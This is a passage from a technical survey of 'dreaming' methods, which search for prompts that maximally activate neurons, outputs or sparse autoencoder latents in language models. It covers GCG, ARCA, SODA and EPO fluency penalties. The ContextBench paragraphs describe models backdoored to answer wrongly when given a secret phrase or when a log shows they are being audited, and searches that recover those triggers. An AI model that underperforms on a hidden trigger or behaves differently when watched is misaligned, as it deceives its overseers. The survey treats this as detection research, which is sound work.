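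Keeping the search continuous had no advantage in speed or accuracy. Słowikowski and Majewski compared their method with SipIt, which checks a real token at every step. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered every one and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the version of their method that tests 2,000 candidates took 17.8 seconds. PEZ also computes its gradients at real tokens, but in a similar test on GPT-2 Small in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), it recovered none of the prompts. So checking real tokens doesn't fully explain SipIt's success. SipIt also solves one position at a time and rules out tokens it has already tried.

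*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent result for a relaxation. They recovered prompts from a model's next-token scores, without access to its hidden states. Their method, SODA, uses a softmax relaxation with a low temperature of 0.05 and no Gumbel noise. On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA exactly recovered 79.5 percent of random prompts of one to ten tokens, compared with 14.1 percent for PEZ and 11.8 percent for GCG, which swaps real tokens one at a time.

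SODA's advantage came from components other than the softmax. When Skapars and colleagues kept only the relaxation, it recovered 23.4 percent, about the same as plain embedding search at 24.6 percent. One of the other components shrinks all the scores by 10 percent at every step, and without it the full method recovered only 20 percent. The shrinking probably helps because a token's score falls to 12 percent of its value after 20 steps without a further increase, which lets tokens that scored low early on, like "hands" in BERT, overtake it. SODA also resets the optimizer every 50 steps and restarts from new random scores every 1,500.

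SODA worked on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but only for short prompts. In a 33-million-parameter model, it recovered all the random three-token prompts and 13.6 percent of the ten-token ones. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the largest model tested, it recovered 93.8 percent of the three-token prompts and none of the ten-token ones.

The search's success at reconstructing prompts also depended heavily on how much information the target contained. The search recovered 99.9 percent of prompts of one to three tokens when given all 50,257 scores for one output token, but only 1.6 percent when given just the highest score and its token. Many prompts may fit such a limited target, so the low figure doesn't prove that the search failed. But it suggests that success at reconstruction is little evidence of success at maximizing a single unit, where the search has only one number to guide it.

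For hidden units in larger models, researchers have mostly turned to searching only among real tokens. Thompson and colleagues list the projection from embeddings to tokens as one of the problems with earlier dreaming work. *ContextBench* (2025) describes continuous prompts and Gumbel-softmax as early approaches that had partial success on smaller models. Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, and all four changed or added real tokens. Because the comparison included no relaxation, it does not show whether one with SODA's shrinking scores and restarts would do better on such units than Gumbel-softmax did on BERT.

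## Searching text by swapping tokens

Searches restricted to real tokens can still use the gradient, but only to choose which tokens to try. They need some guide like this because testing each variant of a prompt takes a run of the model, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, a 12-token prompt has almost 600,000 variants that differ from it by one token.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effects of all these swaps at once. It used character-level classifiers, but the derivation is the same for tokens. If one position of the prompt is represented as a one-hot vector, replacing its token subtracts 1 from the old token's entry and adds 1 to the new token's. The activation therefore changes by about $g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}$, where $g_v$ is the derivative of the activation with respect to entry $v$.

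The model multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, so $g_v = e_v \cdot \nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. This gives the first-order estimate:

$$f(\text{new}) \approx f(\text{old}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla f$$

One forward and one backward pass compute $\nabla f$ at every position. A matrix multiplication then gives the estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

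The estimate extends the slope at the old token in a straight line to the new one. The one-dimensional model from the previous section has tokens at 0, 1 and 3, with activations of 0, 0 and 2. The slope is 12 at token 0 and −12 at token 1, so the estimates are:

| Old token | New token | Estimate | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 × 12 = 12 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 × 12 = 36 | 2 |
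| 1 | 0 | 0 + (−1) × (−12) = 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 2 × (−12) = −24 | 2 |

From token 0, the estimate correctly ranks token 3 above token 1, although both values are far too high. From token 1, it ranks token 3 last, even though token 3 has the highest activation.

How far off the estimate can be depends on how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error is at most

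$$\tfrac{1}{2}L\,\|e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

Between tokens 0 and 1, the slope falls steadily from 12 to −12, so $L$ is 24 and the limit is 12. The estimates for swaps between these two tokens are off by exactly 12.

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for drawing random samples from a discrete distribution. Its sampler uses the same estimate to propose changes. Per step, the sampler is at least $e^{-LD^2/2}$ times as efficient as one that computes the effect of every change exactly, where $D$ is the largest distance that one change can cover. In the paper's example, a grid of weakly coupled magnets, this bound is 67 percent. Doubling $D$ would lower it to 20 percent.

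Grathwohl and colleagues also compared their sampler with several that use a continuous relaxation. On small networks of binary units, the relaxation methods did not scale beyond 200 dimensions, while their sampler worked as well at 1,000 as at lower dimensions. So a gradient can help choose among discrete changes even where following it continuously works badly, though these networks are much simpler than language models.

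### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known search built on this estimate is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which came from research on adversarial prompts. To maximize a unit, it starts from some prompt, often random tokens, and repeats five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and backpropagate from the unit's activation to the one-hot vectors.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest $g_v$. The old token's derivative is the same for every replacement at that position, so it doesn't affect the ranking.
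3. Create $r$ new prompts. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on each new prompt and record the unit's actual activation.
5. Keep the prompt with the highest activation.

The search therefore uses the estimate only to choose which swaps to test. This matters because the estimate is noisy, as Cardoso and colleagues found for sparse autoencoder latents.

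Thompson and colleagues use this loop in their dreaming method, adding a fluency term and setting $k$ to 512. A 12-token prompt then has 6,144 shortlisted swaps, about 1 percent of all possible ones. Each round tests only 32 of them, so any particular shortlisted swap has roughly a 0.5 percent chance of being tested. With $k = 32$ the chance would be about 8 percent. This may be why Thompson and colleagues find that a smaller $k$ makes the search converge faster, although the resulting prompts are less fluent. They suggest starting with a small $k$ and increasing it during the run. A full run on the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The method is slow because every new prompt needs its own forward pass.

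In the one-dimensional model, a search with $k = 1$ that starts at token 1 shortlists only token 0. The search never tests token 3, so computing exact activations can't correct this mistake. But the search has to choose a new prompt, so it moves to token 0 anyway, and from there the estimate ranks token 3 first. Gradient ascent on the embedding never reached token 3 from either token 0 or token 1.

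At token 3 the slope is zero and all the tokens tie, so the search may move away again in the next round. It should therefore also store the best prompt found so far.

### Better estimates and other proposals

The gradient at the current token may be unrepresentative. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced a method called ARCA, which puts $m$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$ into the position in turn and averages the estimates:

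$$\tilde{f}(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_v \cdot \nabla f(v_j) + C$$

Here $\nabla f(v_j)$ is the gradient with token $v_j$ in place, and $C$ is the same for every candidate $v$. ARCA then evaluates the highest-ranked tokens exactly, keeps the best one and moves on to another position.

Suppose that embeddings have one dimension and the slopes at five random tokens are 5, −3, 4, −1 and 5. The average is 2, so tokens with larger embeddings rank higher. A search that used only the slope of −3 would rank them in the opposite order. Averaging helps if the activation has an overall trend that local bumps obscure. The model with tokens at 0, 1 and 3 has no such trend, since its slopes of 12, −12 and 0 average to zero.

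Jones and colleagues tested ARCA by searching for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with a given phrase. For three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded 58 percent of the time. AutoPrompt, which ranks tokens by a single gradient at the current token, succeeded 29 percent of the time, and a Gumbel-softmax relaxation 4 percent. These figures exclude phrases for which every run of every method failed. Jones and colleagues credit the gain over AutoPrompt to ARCA's averaging, which they conjecture makes the estimate less variable and more accurate for distant tokens. Because the targets were outputs, the advantage may not carry over to hidden units. Thompson and colleagues suggest averaging for dreaming too, but their own search uses only the gradient at the current prompt.

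Another option is to prefer nearby tokens, for which the estimate is more reliable. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) chooses swaps at random, with probabilities that rise with the estimated improvement and fall with the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. But a nearby token isn't necessarily better. In the one-dimensional model, a strong enough distance penalty would make a search at token 0 choose token 1 over token 3.

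Beam search chooses candidate tokens from the language model's predictions instead of using the gradient. It keeps a set of prompts, called the beam. At each step it extends every prompt with several tokens to which the model assigns high probability, measures the unit's activation on all the results and keeps those with the highest activation. The forward pass that measures the activation also produces the predictions for the next step, so the search needs no backward pass. Cardoso and colleagues ran this search with a beam of 128 prompts and 32 extensions of each, or 4,096 candidates per step, until the prompts were 10 tokens long.

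The candidates read more like ordinary text than random swaps do, but the search can miss a token that activates the unit strongly if the model gives it a low probability after the current text. Adding tokens only at the end causes another problem when the search measures the activation at the last position, because every new token becomes the last one. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a latent that fires only on the token "foo". The search would end with "foo foo foo", even though changing the words before a single "foo" might have raised the activation more. Their method therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt during its beam search, then switches to swaps.

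Insertions and deletions also let a search change the prompt's length. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a series of swaps. Inserting "not" into "this is good" replaces "good" with "not" and the empty position after it with "good", so the estimated effect is the sum of two first-order estimates. An insertion near the start of a 12-token prompt changes almost every position, and the errors in those estimates can add up.

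A search can avoid this by testing insertions and deletions directly. Cardoso and colleagues ran an extended version of Thompson and colleagues' method in which 50 percent of the changes were gradient-guided swaps, 20 percent were swaps to tokens the model predicted, 15 percent were insertions, and 15 percent were deletions. Prompts could be 8 to 15 tokens long.

### Why the searches stall

A prompt is a local maximum for a token-swap search if no single swap raises the activation. Words made of two tokens are a common reason, as Thompson and colleagues point out. Imagine a unit that responds to animals, and most strongly to "kangaroo", which the model reads as "kan" and "garoo". The prompt contains "big dog", and the activations are:

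| | Second token "dog" | Second token "garoo" |
|---|---|---|
| First token "big" | 2 | 1 |
| First token "kan" | 1 | 6 |

Either swap alone lowers the activation from 2 to 1, but both together raise it to 6, so a search that makes one swap at a time can get stuck. A fluency penalty makes each single swap score even worse, because half a word is improbable text.

The first-order estimate can't reveal such a pair, because it adds its predictions for the two swaps and so leaves out any effect the tokens have only in combination. Trying every pair is impractical, since two positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 give 2.5 billion combinations. Beam search is more likely to find the pair if "kan" stays in the beam for one step, because the model is then likely to propose "garoo". *ContextBench* addresses the problem by periodically having another model rewrite several tokens at once.

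Some patterns have no effect until they are complete. *ContextBench* includes versions of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase. The phrase was to be recovered by searching for text that made wrong answers more likely. When the phrase was the single token "flower", GCG found it in 2.5 percent of cases and Thompson and colleagues' method in 5.1 percent. Neither method found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". If "blooming" has no effect without "flower", adding it alone doesn't improve the search's score, so the search has no basis for keeping it.

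A different target can restore the missing signal. Another model in the benchmark gave wrong answers when the prompt contained a system log indicating that someone was auditing the model. Searches that targeted its answers never found such text. The researchers then used examples with and without these logs to fit a direction in the model's activation space, and searched for prompts that maximized activation along that direction. The resulting prompts caused wrong answers in nearly 100 percent of cases. Perhaps text that only somewhat resembled an audit log still raised the activation partway, which would let the search improve step by step. But fitting the direction required examples of the text that the search was meant to discover.

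This problem can be extreme for sparse autoencoder latents. A latent's activation passes through a ReLU, so while the latent is off, its activation and gradient are both zero and the shortlist is arbitrary. Maximizing the value before the ReLU avoids this, but the gradient may still be a poor guide to the effect of a distant token. Cardoso and colleagues compare some latents to a needle in a haystack because only one token in the vocabulary may activate them. The BERT unit that responded to "for" but not to the most similar tokens was a case of this kind.

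With so many local maxima, the result depends on where the search starts and which swaps it tests. Zhou and Ou show this with a poem by Li Bai. Their search had to fill in the line before "I lower my head and think of home", and it started from the poem's opening line, which is fluent but wrong in that position. It scored each candidate by its probability in context under the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Although the search sometimes accepts a worse line, a single run never left the opening line. Both lines contain the words for "bright moon", but in the correct line they come one character later. A search that can only swap tokens has to overwrite these words and then write them again, and most of the lines in between make little sense.

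Zhou and Ou then ran nine searches in parallel, some of which accepted worse lines more readily, and let them exchange their current lines. This recovered the correct line. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because nine searches take nine times as much computation as one, and nine independent runs might also have found the line.

Cardoso and colleagues measured both kinds of dependence for GCG on 50 latents, most of which were hard to activate. They ran it three times from each of two starting prompts, one written by a language model and one made of random tokens. Runs from the same prompt typically differed by 20 percent of the highest activation in the dataset. The model-written prompt led to a higher activation in 62 percent of cases. The experiment had only one prompt of each kind, which the researchers had chosen as the best and worst of six in an earlier test, so it doesn't show that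 model-written prompts are better in general.

Starting from meaningful text can also make the result harder to interpret. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used a token-swap search to find prompts that move a model's activations away from directions for behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Starting from a related phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts than starting from random tokens, with little loss of effect. This helps when the goal is a usable prompt. But if the search started from a phrase about honesty, a final prompt about honesty is weak evidence of what the direction represents, because the honesty wording may be left over from the starting phrase.

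## Fluency penalties and language model dreaming

A token-swap search that maximizes only activation usually ends in gibberish. One run on a neuron in Pythia-12B reached its highest activation with "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un". Dreaming methods therefore reward fluency as well as activation. The fluency term serves the same purpose as blurring and total-variation penalties for images. It is easier to define because a language model already assigns a probability to any text, whereas researchers had to invent formulas for how plausible an image is.

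### From cross-entropy to perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. The cross-entropy of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it received. Fluency is the mean over the $n$ tokens of a text $t$:

$$C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) = -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(t)$$

Lower values mean more fluent text. The second equality holds because the probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

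Perplexity is the exponential of the mean cross-entropy, $e^{C(t)}$. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, the mean cross-entropy is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

To see which values are normal, Thompson and colleagues measured slices of 12 tokens from the Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. The mean cross-entropy was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1:

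| Text | Mean cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Average slice of the Pile | 3.7 | 40 |
| One standard deviation above | 4.8 | 121 |
| Two standard deviations above | 5.9 | 365 |
| Any text, if the model guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 50,000 |

The paper counts a prompt as within the normal range if its cross-entropy is below about 6. That threshold is high for a language model because a 12-token prompt provides little context.

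An unpenalized search ends in gibberish because fluent prompts are so rare that it has almost no chance of ending on one. The figures above give a rough estimate of $e^{12 \times 3.7}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, prompts of ordinary fluency, which is one in every $10^{37}$ possible 12-token prompts.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues call their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). Its objective subtracts a fluency penalty with weight $\lambda$ from the activation:

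$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,C(t)$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much a token swap must raise the activation to offset a loss of fluency. A swap that makes one token of a 12-token prompt ten times less probable raises the mean cross-entropy by $\ln 10 / 12 \approx 0.19$. At $\lambda = 1$, this swap improves the score only if it raises the activation by more than 0.19. At $\lambda = 10$, the increase must be more than 1.9.

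As with the log-priors used for images, theory doesn't determine the weight on the fluency penalty. The weight depends on the scale of the unit's activations, since a unit with activations around 500 needs a weight about a hundred times as large as a unit with activations around 5 does. It also depends on how much odd text a reader will tolerate.

EPO avoids choosing a single fluency weight by optimizing eight prompts at once, one for each of eight weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. The prompts start out random. In each round, EPO makes 32 children of every prompt, each with one token changed, picking the changes from a gradient shortlist as in GCG. The shortlist uses the gradient of the whole objective, including fluency. For each weight, EPO then keeps whichever of the 256 children scores highest under that weight. A child of a very fluent prompt can therefore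 replace the prompt kept for high activation.

One experiment looked for prompts that Pythia-12B would continue with the word "grand". The activation was the logit of "grand" (its score before the softmax) minus the highest logit of any other token, so a positive value means that "grand" is the most likely next token. Two runs gave seven prompts, and five of them have the highest score for at least one of the eight weights:

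| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Best at $\lambda$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | −2.22 | 47 | 10 |
| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 3.48 | 115 | 1.39, 2.68, 5.18 |
| Retail Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 4.23 | 211 | 0.72 |
| Building Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 4.50 | 411 | 0.37 |
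| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 4.87 | 1,481 | 0.1, 0.19 |

At $\lambda = 0.72$, for example, the third prompt scores $4.23 - 0.72 \times 5.35 = 0.38$, while the second scores 0.06 and the last −0.39. The second prompt scores highest at three weights. EPO allows such duplicates, and Thompson and colleagues report that forbidding them made the results substantially worse.

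The prompts in the table lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which the search found no other that is both more fluent and more activating. A researcher can read down the frontier and stop where the text becomes too strange. Some prompts on a frontier don't score highest at any weight $\lambda$. Suppose that three prompts have cross-entropies of 4, 5 and 6 and activations of 1, 2 and 5. The middle one is on the frontier, but it scores higher than the first only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and higher than the last only if $\lambda$ is above 3. There may therefore be other prompts in the gaps between EPO's results.

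The search still gets stuck in local maxima, so every 30 rounds EPO draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores highest at that weight, and discards the other seven. With the "grand" prompts, this would keep "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its" 89 percent of the time. The frontier is much worse right after a restart, but within ten rounds it is typically better at every level of fluency than it was before the restart.

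A run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 prompts and takes 2,400 backward passes. GCG is the special case with a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$. With 32 children per round, it would test 9,600 prompts in 300 rounds.

### Output tokens and six neurons

The output experiment is a check because anyone can judge whether "grand" is a sensible continuation. "Speaks during its" leads naturally to "grand opening", and an activation of 3.48 makes "grand" about 32 times as likely as the next best token. For "dog", one of the more fluent prompts was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" (*animaux* is French for "animals"), with a perplexity of 91. For "AI", a prompt ending in "It's data, everything an" had a perplexity of 128.

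Thompson and colleagues rejected any prompt that contained the target word, because otherwise the search often just repeated it. They did not compare the remaining prompts with dataset examples, but doing so would have taught little, since an output unit's purpose is known in advance.

Hidden neurons are a harder test. The researchers ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers, which they numbered 0 to 5 instead of picking interesting ones. The table compares the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 with the most activating prompt overall:

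| Layer | Best activation below perplexity 100 | Highest activation | Perplexity at the highest | Share reached below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 | 6% |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 | 73% |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 | 84% |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 | 48% |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 | 66% |

Requiring fluent text reduced activation much more for some neurons than for others, which supports using several weights. For the layer 17 neuron, "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" produced most of the activation that gibberish did. Whether the layer 7 neuron seems to require strange text depends on the cutoff, since a prompt with a perplexity of 112 reached an activation of 1.98, or 58 percent of the maximum. The model gave the layer 2 neuron's most activating prompt a lower probability than uniform guessing over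 all tokens would.

Prompts on one frontier often differ by only a word or two. For the layer 27 neuron, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." had an activation of −0.11. With "m" in place of the final full stop, the activation was 2.27. Replacing "get" with "win" raised it to 2.66. Since each change leaves the rest of the prompt the same, these comparisons suggest that the neuron depends heavily on the unfinished word at the end.

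The words the prompts share are weaker evidence, because after a restart all eight prompts descend from one survivor. "Jace" may appear in most of them because it was in that survivor and did no harm. Cardoso and colleagues consider these near-duplicates a weakness of EPO, because they leave much of the space unexplored.

To find out which words matter, Thompson and colleagues replaced each token in turn with 32 alternatives from the gradient shortlist and recorded the activation after the most and least harmful replacements. If even the least harmful replacement lowers the activation sharply, none of the 32 alternatives is an adequate substitute, and the unit may depend on that exact token. The layer 2 neuron depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also used earlier context. The test changes one position at a time, so it can miss a word that matters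 only when another is absent.

Thompson and colleagues published no dataset examples for these six neurons, so it is unclear whether the prompts reveal anything that a scan of the dataset would have missed. They did compare prompts with dataset examples for two other neurons and for random directions.

### The "example" neuron

Neuron 5 in layer 10, which the paper writes as L10.N5, responds to phrases that introduce examples. It is the neuron on which Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times, with maxima between 2.4 and 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the maxima ranged from 0 to 8.6. Some of the prompts were:

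| Type | Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| Misspelling | company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| Combined phrases | priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Combined phrases | Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. | 7.43 | 8.02 |
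| Highest activation | following column: Thedate*KKril%). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The neuron also responded to the Spanish word *ejemplo*. Almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contained an example-related phrase. The first prompt in the table is slightly more fluent than an average slice of the Pile, so the search could find this neuron's main pattern without producing unnatural text.

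For comparison, the researchers scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 most activating examples. At a cross-entropy of about 4, dreaming reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any in the scanned text, and less fluent text raised them further. The 60 dreaming runs processed only about 55 million tokens, not counting gradients, so dreaming's advantage did not come from processing more text. But the result pools all 60 runs, and a single run could have ended at an activation of 2.4, well below the level where the example-related phrases appear.

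Thompson and colleagues argue that dreaming finds rare triggers, such as "exmaple", that a scan would probably miss. They also suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately, so that a combination like "ie for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. The prompts in the table give this second idea little support. The prompt with "example f.ie." activates the neuron barely more than the ordinary "so for example", and the highest activation comes from a prompt with only "example,". The rest of the text also differs between prompts, so testing the idea would require measuring each phrase alone and both together in otherwise identical text.

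The search also does not describe the neuron's behaviour at lower activations. Many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to about 5, so the neuron is polysemantic at these levels. Calling it the "example" neuron is accurate only for its strongest activations.

### A neuron that remained unclear

Neuron 1000 in layer 3 was polysemantic even at its highest activations. Judging from the prompts, it may respond to words for components (such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem"), list markers (such as "1:" and "2:") and the word "depending". The last few tokens mattered most, which Thompson and colleagues describe as common in early layers.

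The best dataset example had an activation of 4.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.3. Dreaming exceeded that activation, but the researchers still found the neuron's behaviour hard to decipher and say that dreaming provided only a little evidence about its function. Since the search had worked as intended, the difficulty probably lay in the choice of unit.

### Random directions in the residual stream

The largest comparison used random directions in the residual stream, which has 5,120 dimensions in Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 directions in each of seven layers, normalized the stream and maximized its dot product with each direction. Some directions are much easier to activate than others, so they expressed every result as a z-score:

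$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, and $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are its mean and standard deviation over 1,024 prompts of random tokens. A z-score of 5 means the activation is five standard deviations above that mean.

"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" compares the highest-activating random prompts, examples from 100 million tokens of the Pile, and prompts from evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO). Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest activations. When EPO prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6, dataset examples tended to score slightly higher, although the two distributions were broadly similar.

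So for these directions, EPO's gains came from unusual text. The dataset may still not contain the best possible fluent inputs, since the search may have missed better ones. The result for L10.N5 was based on 60 runs, but the paper does not mention repeated runs for the random directions.

The limit may also have put EPO at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers did not apply it to the dataset examples, which they knew to be real text. If cross-entropy in the Pile is roughly normally distributed, about 2 percent of its slices lie above 6. That is more than 150,000 slices in 100 million tokens, and the most activating examples could well be among them. A stricter comparison would apply the same limit to EPO's outputs and the dataset examples.

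The experiment shows that fluent prompts can produce activations close to the maximum. Among prompts whose activations are within three $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ of the best one found, the most fluent have cross-entropies distributed much like those of the Pile. Whether three standard deviations is a small drop depends on the direction, and EPO reached lower activations in the middle layers than elsewhere.

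### What a fluency score leaves out

Cross-entropy separates readable text from gibberish well. In *ContextBench*, five people rated the fluency of 80 passages that language models and EPO variants had written into short stories. The rank correlation between their mean ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94. Cross-entropy is less reliable when the texts differ in length, contain repetition or are already fluent.

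Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Short passages tended to have much higher perplexities than long ones. The sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" has a perplexity of 188 by itself, and 61 together with the sentence before it. A perplexity limit such as 6 is therefore only meaningful for prompts of about the length used to set it.

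Repetition is a more serious problem because it can make bad text look fluent. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36. A few very improbable passages inflate these averages, but perplexity rose in only 2.4 percent of cases. Repeating a single token once raised perplexity in 70 percent of passages. The penalty thus tends to discourage a doubled word even though it tends to reward a repeated phrase.

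Repetition can make a phrase more probable to a language model even when the phrase makes no sense. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, had a language model read sentences repeated many times, including strings of random tokens. After a single repetition, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, also found that a phrase usually becomes more probable with each repetition.

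A 12-token dream is long enough to lower its average cross-entropy by repeating itself. Suppose six nonsense tokens have an average cross-entropy of 6, and the same six average 1 when repeated. The whole prompt then averages 3.5, so it scores as more fluent than an average slice of the Pile. *ContextBench* guards against repetition by accepting only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range based on human-written text, but this prompt would still pass.

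Averaging over tokens also hides which tokens are improbable. Eleven tokens at 3 and one at 12 have a mean of 3.75, so a prompt can contain one very improbable token and still have an ordinary average. "Wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" has a perplexity of 29, below the average for the Pile, although it ends in a fragment. If the improbable token causes most of the activation, the fluent words around it may mislead readers about what the unit detects.

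The score also depends on the model that computes it. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the network under study and to score fluency, so strange text escapes the penalty if Pythia assigns it high probability. Another model can compute the score if it divides text into the same tokens. The researchers report that larger scoring models took more compute but produced dreams that people found easier to understand.

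A fluency penalty would have a problem even with a perfect language model, because the most probable text is not typical text. If a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time is tossed 12 times, the most probable single sequence is 12 heads, with a probability of 3.2 percent. Any particular sequence with nine heads has a probability of only 0.12 percent, but there are 220 such sequences, with a combined probability of 26 percent. The mean cross-entropy is 0.29 for 12 heads and 0.56 for nine, so the penalty is lower for 12 heads even though getting nine heads is far more likely.

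Language models behave similarly when a program searches for their most probable continuations. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that always choosing the most probable next token produced text in which 43 percent of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Human writing regularly includes mildly surprising words. According to *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), the surprisal of each word (its negative log probability) tends to be close to its expected value given the words before it.

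Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, asked people to rate human-written and GPT-2 stories. The best-rated stories had probabilities close to the average for random samples from the model, while many of the worst-rated ones were much more probable. Quality therefore improves with probability only up to a point. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.94 in *ContextBench* if few of its 80 passages were past that point.

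Few of EPO's published prompts seem to be excessively probable. The most fluent prompt that Thompson and colleagues list for any output or neuron has a perplexity of 25, or a cross-entropy of 3.2, which is less than half a standard deviation below the mean of the Pile. Excess probability would become a bigger concern with larger penalty weights, longer prompts or a better search. One remedy is to penalize the cross-entropy's distance from an ordinary value, for example with $\lambda\,|C(t) - 3.7|$, instead of rewarding more probable text without limit. Cardoso and colleagues use a simpler option in their own method, which applies no penalty below a chosen threshold. They also found that adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not make its prompts noticeably easier to interpret.

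## Sparse autoencoder latents and comparisons of the search methods

Sparse autoencoder latents have become the usual targets for dreaming because each latent ideally responds to a single concept. A search on a polysemantic neuron can settle on any of several unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to tell whether the search has worked. *ContextBench*, which tests methods for rewriting text so that it activates a chosen unit, gives this as a reason for using latents.

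Latents are also convenient to study because Gemma Scope and similar collections are public. For each latent, Neuronpedia publishes dataset examples, the share of tokens that activate it, and a description written by a language model. This lets researchers compare a prompt found by search with the corpus text that activates the latent most strongly, without scanning the corpus again.

### Early trials and pairs of latents

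In 2024, researchers tried EPO, which rewards both activation and fluency, on latents in GPT-2 Small and the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a GPT-2 latent that fires on text about legalization, EPO found a mostly readable prompt with a higher activation than any dataset example. But the dataset had only about 3 million tokens (24,576 passages of 128 tokens each). Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens for their "example" neuron, and a scan of that size might have found a better passage here too.

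The Gemma trials overturned the interpretation of one latent. The researchers had thought it detected prohibitions, but EPO's prompts for it were mostly about meetings. The researchers did not test the meetings interpretation on ordinary text, so the prompts are stronger evidence that the latent doesn't detect prohibitions than that it detects meetings.

Another Gemma latent fires when a token repeats, but one of its highest-scoring prompts contained "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", only once. The researchers suspected that the search had picked a token that the latent makes the model more likely to output, rather than one that makes the latent fire. This is plausible because they maximized the residual stream's dot product with the latent's decoder direction. That direction describes what the latent adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when the latent fires.

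The fluency term also caused odd fragments such as "increa" and "secon" to dominate the first position of the prompts, because Gemma gives them high probabilities at the very start of a text. Putting the model's usual chat opening before each prompt fixed this.

The same researchers searched for text that activates two latents at once. Simply adding the activations $f_i$ and $f_j$ doesn't work well, because the search can raise one and ignore the other. They used a function that rewards balance, which without its minor adjustments is

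$$\left(f_i^{0.1} + f_j^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

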